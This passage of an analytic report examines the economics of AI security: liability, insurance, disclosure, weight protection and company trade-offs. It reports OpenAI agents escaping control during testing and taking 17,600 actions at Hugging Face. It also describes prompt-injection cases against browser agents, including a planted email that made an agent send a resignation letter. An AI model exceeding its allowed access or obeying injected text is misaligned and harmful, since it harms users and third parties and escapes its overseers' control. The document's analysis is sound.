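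For OpenAI, this was a failure to contain its own agents rather than a criminal attack, but for Hugging Face it was an ordinary security breach. Both companies could have prevented it. At first, all of the harm fell outside OpenAI, and the lawsuit is a test of how much of it OpenAI must pay for.

California claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and letting agents enter other people's systems. It also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that unsafe testing could do more damage to companies, public bodies and people online than it is worth to society. That is close to an economist's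 test because it includes losses that don't appear in OpenAI's accounts.

The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If 80 incidents each counted once against each of the two named OpenAI organisations, the total would be $400,000. Delaying a new model by four days would cost more than that for the illustrative AI service that would gain $40 million a year from it. If each of the 17,600 actions at Hugging Face counted in the same way, the total would be $88 million.

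The other remedies could cost more. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change how it works and give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. An order to test more slowly would affect the trade-off between speed and safety that led to the alleged failures.

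OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled yet, but OpenAI has already incurred costs from the break-in by hiring outside advisers, tightening its test environments and answering a subpoena. A group of 15 states has also made demands of the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

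### Security duties in law

Some laws impose security duties before anything goes wrong. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack. The maximum fine for failing to do so is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher. The better-known maximum of €35 million or 7% applies to banned uses of AI. A 2025 California law on the most advanced ("frontier") AI models requires large developers to publish, among other things, how they protect their unreleased model weights. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

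These rules apply mainly to developers, and much of their content concerns model weights, which developers already have a strong reason to guard. A retailer whose AI agent leaks personal records is more likely to face data protection law. In the EU, people whose records are leaked can complain to a regulator and claim compensation, so the retailer bears some of their loss.

Allmendinger and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of pressure matters. In 67% of system failures, a category that includes errors and successful attacks, companies' filings covered the type of risk involved. The figure was only 2% for harms to society at large, such as disinformation, for which hardly any individual can sue. Fraud fits the same pattern, since victims bear most of the loss when scammers misuse a company's AI, and companies never disclosed the risk in 42% of cases. But the filings can't show whether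 liability also led companies to take more precautions.

### Insurance

A company whose insurer will pay for a breach has less reason to prevent one, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers can counter it by making customers bear part of each loss, charging careless customers more, monitoring them, or refusing to cover companies that lack basic protection. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout asks when these measures prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the answer but didn't fund the paper.

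Trout starts from the premise that insurance can improve safety only if something has already distorted a company's incentives. The classic distortion is being judgment-proof, which means having too little money to pay for the harm one causes. In the earlier Gordon–Loeb example, a breach cost $40 million in total and an undefended company had a 50% chance of suffering one. If the company is legally liable for the full $40 million but owns only $10 million, it behaves as if the breach cost $10 million, because it can't lose more than it has. The table compares this case with two kinds of insurance that pay the whole loss, at a premium equal to the insurer's expected payout.

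| | Security spending | Breach probability | Company's expected cost, including any premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $1.24 million | 22% | $3.5 million |
| Premium falls as security improves | $3.47 million | 11% | $7.9 million |
| Insurer can't observe security | Nothing | 50% | $20 million |

If the premium tracks the company's security, the company chooses the security budget that is best for everyone. If the insurer can't observe its security, the company has no reason to spend anything on it, and the premium would be twice what the company owns. The company would not buy either policy voluntarily, because going uninsured costs it less than half as much. The improvement therefore depends on a law or a client that requires insurance, and a company facing a $7.9 million bill might drop the product instead.

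Small companies run out of money sooner, so this distortion affects them most, though the damage from a catastrophe could exceed the assets of even the largest developer. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people outside the transaction, because neither customers nor competitors punish the company for those, and because managers tend to underestimate rare disasters. He expects it to help much less with ordinary product accidents, where customers can go elsewhere and liability already works reasonably well.

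The retailer's agent could cause both kinds of harm at once. Leaking a shopper's records is closer to a product accident, but a gift recipient whose address leaks is an outsider. By Trout's reasoning, the shopper would already be fairly well protected if shoppers could compare retailers' security, but they mostly can't. Trout lists this lack of information among the distortions that insurance might correct, so insurers may have more room to improve ordinary AI security than the paper's general conclusion suggests.

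Trout doesn't expect the market to produce the kind of insurance that would help most. Insurance policies typically exclude catastrophes. He would prefer a law requiring a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally with a single specialised insurer that they own jointly. The law would also bar a developer from meeting this requirement with an insurer it alone owns, because the risk would stay within the company.

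Insurers have been moving away from covering everyday AI losses. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. An exclusion leaves the policyholder to bear the loss, which gives a company more reason to be careful only if it has the money to pay. If it doesn't, its victims also lose the insurance payment they would have received.

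An insurer has to observe good security to reward it, and that costs money. The retailer's filter reduces its expected loss by $50,000 a year and costs $30,000, a gain of $20,000. If checking that the filter works costs the insurer more than $20,000 a year, a discount for a working filter isn't worth offering. The insurer could send a questionnaire for almost nothing, but then it would reward companies for owning a filter whether or not it worked. Insurers do have years of claims data on ordinary precautions such as patching, as Marsh McLennan's studies show. They have far less on AI agents, which have existed for only a few years and change with each new model.

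### Caution, paperwork and silence

Making companies pay for more of the harm can also lead them to use AI less. In Choi's model, a company with an AI capability of 1 and a loss factor of 2 chooses a deployment level of 2.17. If liability raises the loss factor to 3, it spends 25% more on security and deploys 29% less AI. This smaller deployment is an improvement when the added liability reflects real harm to other people, because the company had been ignoring some of that harm. But the public loses useful services when courts award damages that exceed the harm or misjudge who caused it.

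There is better evidence that rules can lead companies to publish warnings that are less useful to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research that found companies' warnings about cybersecurity to be linked with later breaches, so investors could learn something from them. After the SEC issued guidance on such warnings in 2011, companies began to include them whatever their actual exposure, and the link weakened. Allmendinger and colleagues also cite a study by Jiang and colleagues in which share prices reacted less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk, perhaps because investors had allowed for it in advance. But if a standard paragraph in the annual report is enough to reduce the fall in share price, companies can limit their losses for much less than it would cost to fix the system.

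Critics of regulation by insurance have a similar complaint. Trout acknowledges that insurers have sometimes encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability, and have sometimes undercharged for risk to win business.

Disclosure rules sometimes change how companies behave. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study of American mines in which injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. An injury count is harder to fake than a paragraph about possible risks, so requiring companies to publicly report successful attacks on their AI systems might work better than requiring them to describe their policies.

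Companies may also look less hard for problems if their findings can be used against them. Ostertág and Stanek cite research on more than 3,600 American companies which found that laws requiring notice of data breaches raised the risk of a later crash in the share price. Another study attributes such effects to managers who hold back bad news. California's complaint against OpenAI draws partly on the company's own published reports and its answers to investigators. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little, because the company had made only 27 loss-of-control incidents public while telling investigators of more than 80. A developer reading the complaint could conclude that it should publish everything promptly, or that it should look less hard for incidents. Lower penalties for incidents that a company finds and reports itself would give companies more reason to look for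 and disclose them, but would also punish some careless companies too lightly.

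## Four company decisions between security and revenue

Fines, lawsuits and lost customers come after a security failure, but managers have to decide beforehand how much risk to take. Some companies have publicly explained their choices. OpenAI did so when it launched an AI browser, several developers did so in their policies on protecting model weights, Anthropic when it delayed a new model, and Microsoft when it tied executives' pay to security.

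### Launching AI browsers

On 21 October 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in AI agent. The agent can read pages, fill in forms and act on sites where the user has logged in, such as webmail. It therefore combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out, as the Frontier Model Forum had warned against. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote on X the next day that prompt injection was still "a frontier, unsolved security problem" and that attackers would put a lot of effort into exploiting it.

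OpenAI launched anyway, with restrictions. The agent could not download files or install extensions, and on some sensitive sites, such as banks, it stopped unless the user was watching. Users could also run it in a logged-out mode, without access to their accounts. That mode removes most of what an attacker could steal but also much of the agent's usefulness, and OpenAI left the choice to the user.

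Competitors took different risks. Perplexity, an AI search company, released its Comet browser to its highest-paying subscribers in July 2025 and made it free in October. Between those releases, Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that text planted on a web page could make Comet's agent access the user's email. Anthropic began a pilot with 1,000 subscribers in August, kept its agent off financial sites, and opened it to all paying subscribers in December. Google described its defences in December, including a separate model that checks each planned action without reading the web page, so text on the page can't easily manipulate it. Google opened its agent to paying American subscribers in January 2026.

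If the companies had waited for a complete solution to prompt injection, they would probably never have launched their agents. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. The companies were choosing how long to keep improving their agents before launch and how much to restrict them.

Suppose an agent attracts a million extra subscribers at $20 a month, or $240 million a year, and attackers succeed against 10% of them once a year. If the average victim loses $100, losses total $10 million, and the launch would be worthwhile even if the company compensated everyone. If the average victim loses $3,000, losses total $300 million, more than the revenue, but a company that compensates nobody still earns $240 million. In 2025 a developer could estimate its subscription revenue far more accurately than its users' losses,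 because attackers had had little time to work on browser agents.

OpenAI added protection after the launch. By December it had trained an AI attacker to search for new injections, so it could train the agent to resist them before criminals found them. In one example OpenAI published, a planted email made the agent send the user's boss a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that closes off many of the ways ChatGPT could send data out, and offered it first to organisations.

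Tests of Claude Opus 5 suggest that agents have since become much harder to fool, though they still lack a robust defence. The first users of AI browsers therefore took a much higher risk than people who started a year later. A later launch would have reduced that risk, but developers might have improved their defences more slowly without a live product to protect.

### Protecting weights from rivals and from states

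In *Why Security Comes First*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and one of Askell's co-authors, argues that developers do need encouragement to guard their own weights. He argues that a company with lax security might never discover a theft by Russian or Chinese hackers, and that the public might not hear of it even if the company did. The company pays for better security, but the whole country or the world may suffer from the lack of it. A company that did far more on security than its competitors could also slow its own research and give them an advantage.

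The incentive depends on who the thief is. Suppose better protection would cut the yearly chance of each of two kinds of theft from 5% to 1%.

| Illustrative figures | A rival sells a copy | A state uses a copy in secret |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's loss | $2 billion | $100 million |
| Other people's loss | None | $20 billion |
| Value of the protection to the developer | $80 million a year | $4 million a year |
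| Value of the protection to everyone | At most $80 million a year | $804 million a year |

The figure for everyone is "at most" $80 million in the first case because people who buy the cheap copy gain something. Together, the two benefits are worth $84 million a year to the developer. Strong security could easily cost more than that by slowing the company down. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the blogger Zvi, or about $67 billion a year. If stricter security reduced revenue of that size by only 1%, it would cost about $670 million a year, making it worthwhile for society but not for the company.

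This example probably understates a developer's interest in stopping states from stealing its model weights. A government could pass the stolen weights to its own country's AI companies, which would then compete with the developer. A developer known for strong security might also win government contracts.

RAND, an American research institute, ranks the security of model weights from SL1 to SL5 by the attackers a system can probably stop. According to Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article from mid-2026, a system at SL3 can stop criminal gangs and insiders, and one at SL4 can stop most standard operations by the leading state-level hackers. A system at SL5 could plausibly stop most of those hackers' top-priority operations. The article puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3.

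AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety policies, compared what three developers had promised as of 2025.

| Developer | Promised protection for weights | When it might relax its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A "High" standard that doesn't specify which attackers it should stop, and a "Critical" one to be defined later | Another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would announce the change and stay more protective than that developer |
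| Google DeepMind | Recommended levels from about SL2 to SL4, depending on the model's abilities | Other developers don't adopt similar protection |
| Anthropic | Protection against most attackers, but not against states that target it specifically or against some insiders. Protection against states would come with more capable models | Another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act |

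AI Lab Watch considers these levels very inadequate for AI that can greatly speed up AI research. If a thief can copy such a model immediately, its developer can't spend much time on safety without falling behind. AI Lab Watch also argues that no company will adopt SL5 unilaterally, because the precautions would slow its work and make it less competitive.

Each developer reserved the right to do less if others did less. Companies can sustain high standards this way, as in the example of the two developers who each test only if the other does, but each has to know what the others are doing. AI Lab Watch points out that a company can't readily prove how secure it is, even if it wants to. Competitors will therefore suspect one another of cutting corners and may wrongly conclude that the condition for relaxing their own standards has been met.

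Waiting until protection against states is clearly necessary won't work. AI Lab Watch's impression from talking to security specialists is that reaching SL5 takes a couple of years and that spending more money can't speed it up much. A developer would have to start on the slow parts, such as secure buildings and chips, about two years before it has a model that needs them. Brundage similarly argues that AI may speed up safety research but can't do much to speed up construction.

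AI Lab Watch also criticised how Anthropic met its own standard. Shortly before the standard took effect, Anthropic excluded from it attacks by insiders who could request access to systems that handle model weights. AI Lab Watch infers that Anthropic couldn't have complied otherwise. The exception matters because an outsider who takes over such an employee's account gains the same access.

Developers have done some expensive work since then. According to Attack Surface AI, Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 described limits on how much data can leave its network and a control that lets only approved programs run, which is one of RAND's SL4 measures. In April, an unauthorised group still reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release, through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. A month earlier, a misconfigured publishing system had revealed the model's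 existence, and Anthropic had accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. None of these lapses involved stolen weights. They resemble the open customer database more than a sophisticated state operation, and preventing them would have required ordinary access controls rather than SL5.

Distillation gives developers a stronger commercial reason to act, because the copied model competes for the same customers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including Moonshot AI, of sending its models more than 16 million queries through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also earned revenue from those queries, but at five cents each, it would have collected about $800,000, far less than a capable rival could cost it.

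Refusing to serve customers who might distil a model can cost much more. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operated. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, later put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that he cited the decision as evidence that the company puts safety ahead of sales. The decision also protected Anthropic's business, since one reason the company gave was that such customers could use distillation to compete with it.

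### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic had to describe its own trade-offs to investors when it prepared to sell shares to the public. It published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, raising $81 billion. A company can face lawsuits over false statements in a prospectus, so the document is in one way better evidence than an essay by a chief executive. But it is biased toward listing every conceivable risk, because doing so protects the company from later complaints. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, who says that long lists of risks are common. Anthropic's was unusually long, at 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, which owns a competing AI developer.

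Anthropic warned that its models might improve too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It also warned that it might discover a model's dangerous abilities only after launch and have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). That expense gives a developer a reason to test before launch, but also a reason to leave a flawed model on sale if most of the harm falls on other people.

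Anthropic told investors that customers or others might sue it over harm from its models and that it might not be able to insure itself adequately. CBS News quotes its warning that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. This fits Trout's expectation that insurers won't offer catastrophe coverage without a law requiring it.

Anthropic also warned that a serious incident involving any leading developer's AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Other developers therefore bear some of the harm from one company's carelessness and share the benefit of its care. This gives them all a reason to want common rules, because without such rules each has an incentive to spend too little on security.

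The newsletter Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Zvi read the prospectus closely and found that Anthropic was willing to slow down at the frontier only if the whole industry did. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI. Zvi concluded that, to look like a normal company, Anthropic had played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

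Anthropic nevertheless disclosed in the prospectus that it had recently delayed the start of training for a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft of the weights.

### The delays of autumn 2026

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the company wasn't satisfied by January. He explained the delay on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that AI's risks depend largely on the choices of the people who build it, and that companies need to slow down enough to manage those risks.

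Anthropic planned to use the time to build new computing systems to better protect the weights, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that it also moved more than 100 additional technical employees to safety and security. Zvi puts its headcount at about 5,300, so these employees were around 2% of all staff, though a larger share of its engineers and researchers.

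Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. In June it had instead launched Fable 5 with blunt filters and refined them later. Pausing protects outsiders better than releasing a model with weak filters and annoys customers less than releasing one with blunt filters, but it delays revenue. Amodei said such setbacks had caused "costly delays".

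He had made a similar claim about Mythos in October, when he wrote that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

The cost of the training delay is hard to estimate from outside the company. If the next model raised Anthropic's revenue by 20%, as assumed earlier for the illustrative AI service, each week's delay in its release would cost about $260 million. Six weeks would cost about $1.6 billion, a little over 1% of the $131 billion in cash and short-term investments Anthropic held at the end of June. The actual cost could be much lower, because a model that starts training six weeks late won't necessarily launch six weeks late.

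Money is therefore not Anthropic's main constraint. Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads by three months, that delay could use up half its lead.

WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise is weak evidence about the cost of the delay, since investors had known of the delay since the prospectus. Tech Trenches reports that MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was also adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them. The shares had traded for barely a week, too short a time for an analyst to estimate the normal return needed for an event study.

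### How much the delay achieves

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated how much each of Anthropic's measures would slow progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

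Anthropic's measures also include a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Lifland compares this with the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require.

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
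| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide ranges, and the second row generously assumes that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small model improvement. A short wait can add up to a large effect because it applies to each new model, while the training delay happens once.

Lifland's estimate leaves out part of Anthropic's stated purpose for the six-week delay. If the new computing systems are ready before training starts, the weights will be better protected from the first day, even if equally capable AI arrives at almost the same time. That lowers the probability of theft in the table of rivals and states. The value of the delay then depends on what Anthropic's engineers do with it.

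Outsiders can't easily check this either. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic is the only source for both the original and the new start date, and alone decides when the security work is good enough. Given the legal risk in the prospectus, the newsletter accepts that something was really delayed, but it objects that the products due for sale that quarter arrived on time. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, ten days before the listing.

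The 14-day wait is just as hard to check. Anthropic exempts safety and security work and decides for itself what qualifies. It has begun to admit outside evaluators, who could in principle check, but Tech Trenches found no commitment to have anyone log which projects used the new model.

### Critics of Anthropic's choices

The day before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The coalition accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

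The statement came before Amodei's second essay, so its signatories were not judging the measures he announced in the essay. They might still object to those measures, since a pause that Anthropic can end whenever it likes is weaker than the commitments the company dropped. Lifland calls the essay a step in the right direction but wants companies to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to allow time for an agreement with China.

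In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, David Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators and bank regulators, because regulators can impose serious penalties. Amodei seems to accept part of the argument. He wrote in his first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom, and in his second that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

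His defence is that competition can also work in the other direction, which he calls a race to the top. When a responsible practice leads recruits to choose Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The job market would then reward safety even if customers can't judge security. But Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates mention the practice only because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead the other companies about its importance.

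This mechanism should also favour practices that candidates can see. A published policy on AI welfare or safety research might attract recruits, but an applicant can't compare how well two companies isolate their model weights.

Anthropic has relaxed some standards in the same period. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company rewrote a threshold for safeguards against novel weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build such weapons, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may provide significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but it also spares Anthropic the cost of any stricter measures the old wording might have required.

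### Microsoft's pay for security

Amodei could order a delay himself, but in most large companies the managers who decide whether to fix a flaw or finish a feature earn bonuses that reward growth. Microsoft tried to change that in 2024, after an official investigation into an intrusion unrelated to AI. In 2023, hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft key to forge logins and break into the email of 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported in April 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

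The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. It used detailed activity logs that Microsoft sold as part of a more expensive subscription, so customers on cheaper plans could not have found the hackers in the same way. Microsoft was earning money from a tool that customers needed to detect failures in Microsoft's own security. It later made more of the logs available to all customers. The panel also urged Microsoft's leaders to consider postponing new cloud features until security had improved substantially.

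In May 2024, Microsoft announced that part of its senior executives' pay would depend on progress in security. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June that security would determine one-third of the individual-performance portion of each senior executive's annual bonus, starting in July.

Little of chief executive Satya Nadella's pay depended on security. Under the usual formula, his cash bonus for the year to June 2024 would have been about $10.7 million. Security affected only the individual part of the bonus, so less than a third of the whole bonus depended on it. A third would be about $3.6 million, or roughly 4% of his total pay that year. His stock award was worth about $71 million, so a 5% rise in its value would have brought him about the same amount.

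The pay link did not yet apply to that year, but Nadella asked the board to reduce his bonus because of the security failures, and it paid him a bonus of $5.2 million. His total pay still rose 63%, to $79.1 million, mainly because of the stock award. His total pay rose again the next year, the first in which the pay link applied, to $96.5 million.

A small bonus can still matter if it leads a board to ask about security every year. Microsoft also made security part of every employee's performance review, which probably affects more daily decisions than the pay of a few executives does. Stock awards also give its executives some reason to care about security, though studies suggest that a typical breach lowers share prices only slightly.

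Microsoft reported in April 2025 that the equivalent of 34,000 engineers had worked full-time on its security programme for 11 months. If each engineer cost an illustrative $200,000 a year, that labour would cost about $6.2 billion, far more than the bonuses at stake. Microsoft said it had nearly completed five of the programme's 28 objectives and made significant progress on 11 others.

This spending can't be credited to the pay link, because Microsoft started the programme in November 2023, six months before it announced the link. Official criticism and the risk of losing government customers could explain both the spending and the link. Microsoft also chose the objectives and judged its own progress, and the hours worked don't measure how much protection that effort produced.

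In July 2025, hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, on servers that customers ran themselves. Microsoft had released a fix earlier that month, but it was incomplete. The security company Eye Security counted more than 400 victims. One failure in an old product doesn't show that the programme was useless. The victims, like those of the email intrusion, were Microsoft's customers.

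### The refusals nobody announces

Most of the trade-offs that the public hears about are ones that companies chose to disclose. Amodei has good reason to publicise a delay or a lost customer, because it supports his argument that Anthropic behaves responsibly, but a manager who turned down a request for better filters has no reason to announce it.

Microsoft is also a rare example of a company accused of refusing to fix a security weakness. In June 2024, ProPublica reported that Andrew Harris, a former employee, had found a weakness in Microsoft's login software in 2016 and urged the company for years to address it. Harris said managers resisted, partly because admitting the problem could have endangered a large government contract. Russian hackers later used the weakness in the SolarWinds attacks, which reached several US agencies. Microsoft told ProPublica that protecting customers was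 always its highest priority.

The public learned of this decision only because a major attack followed and an insider was willing to talk. If a company refused ninety security requests that were poor value and ten that were reckless to refuse, outsiders would probably hear about at most one of the ten. Published cases therefore can't show how often companies choose revenue over security, or how often they are right to do so.

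Companies sometimes disclose failures that embarrass them. Anthropic disclosed that it had run the 133 million contractor conversations without its biological weapons filters, and said it did so partly to prompt other developers to check their own systems. But it withheld an incident from the same report. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of its directors, can demand an outside audit of such reports but has not done so.

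Outside evaluators with employee-level access could see unpublished budget requests, including those that managers refused. But Zvi reports that developers have not let evaluators see everything employees can, partly to protect their intellectual property. Lawsuits may reveal more, since courts can order companies to hand over internal documents, as might happen in California's case against OpenAI.
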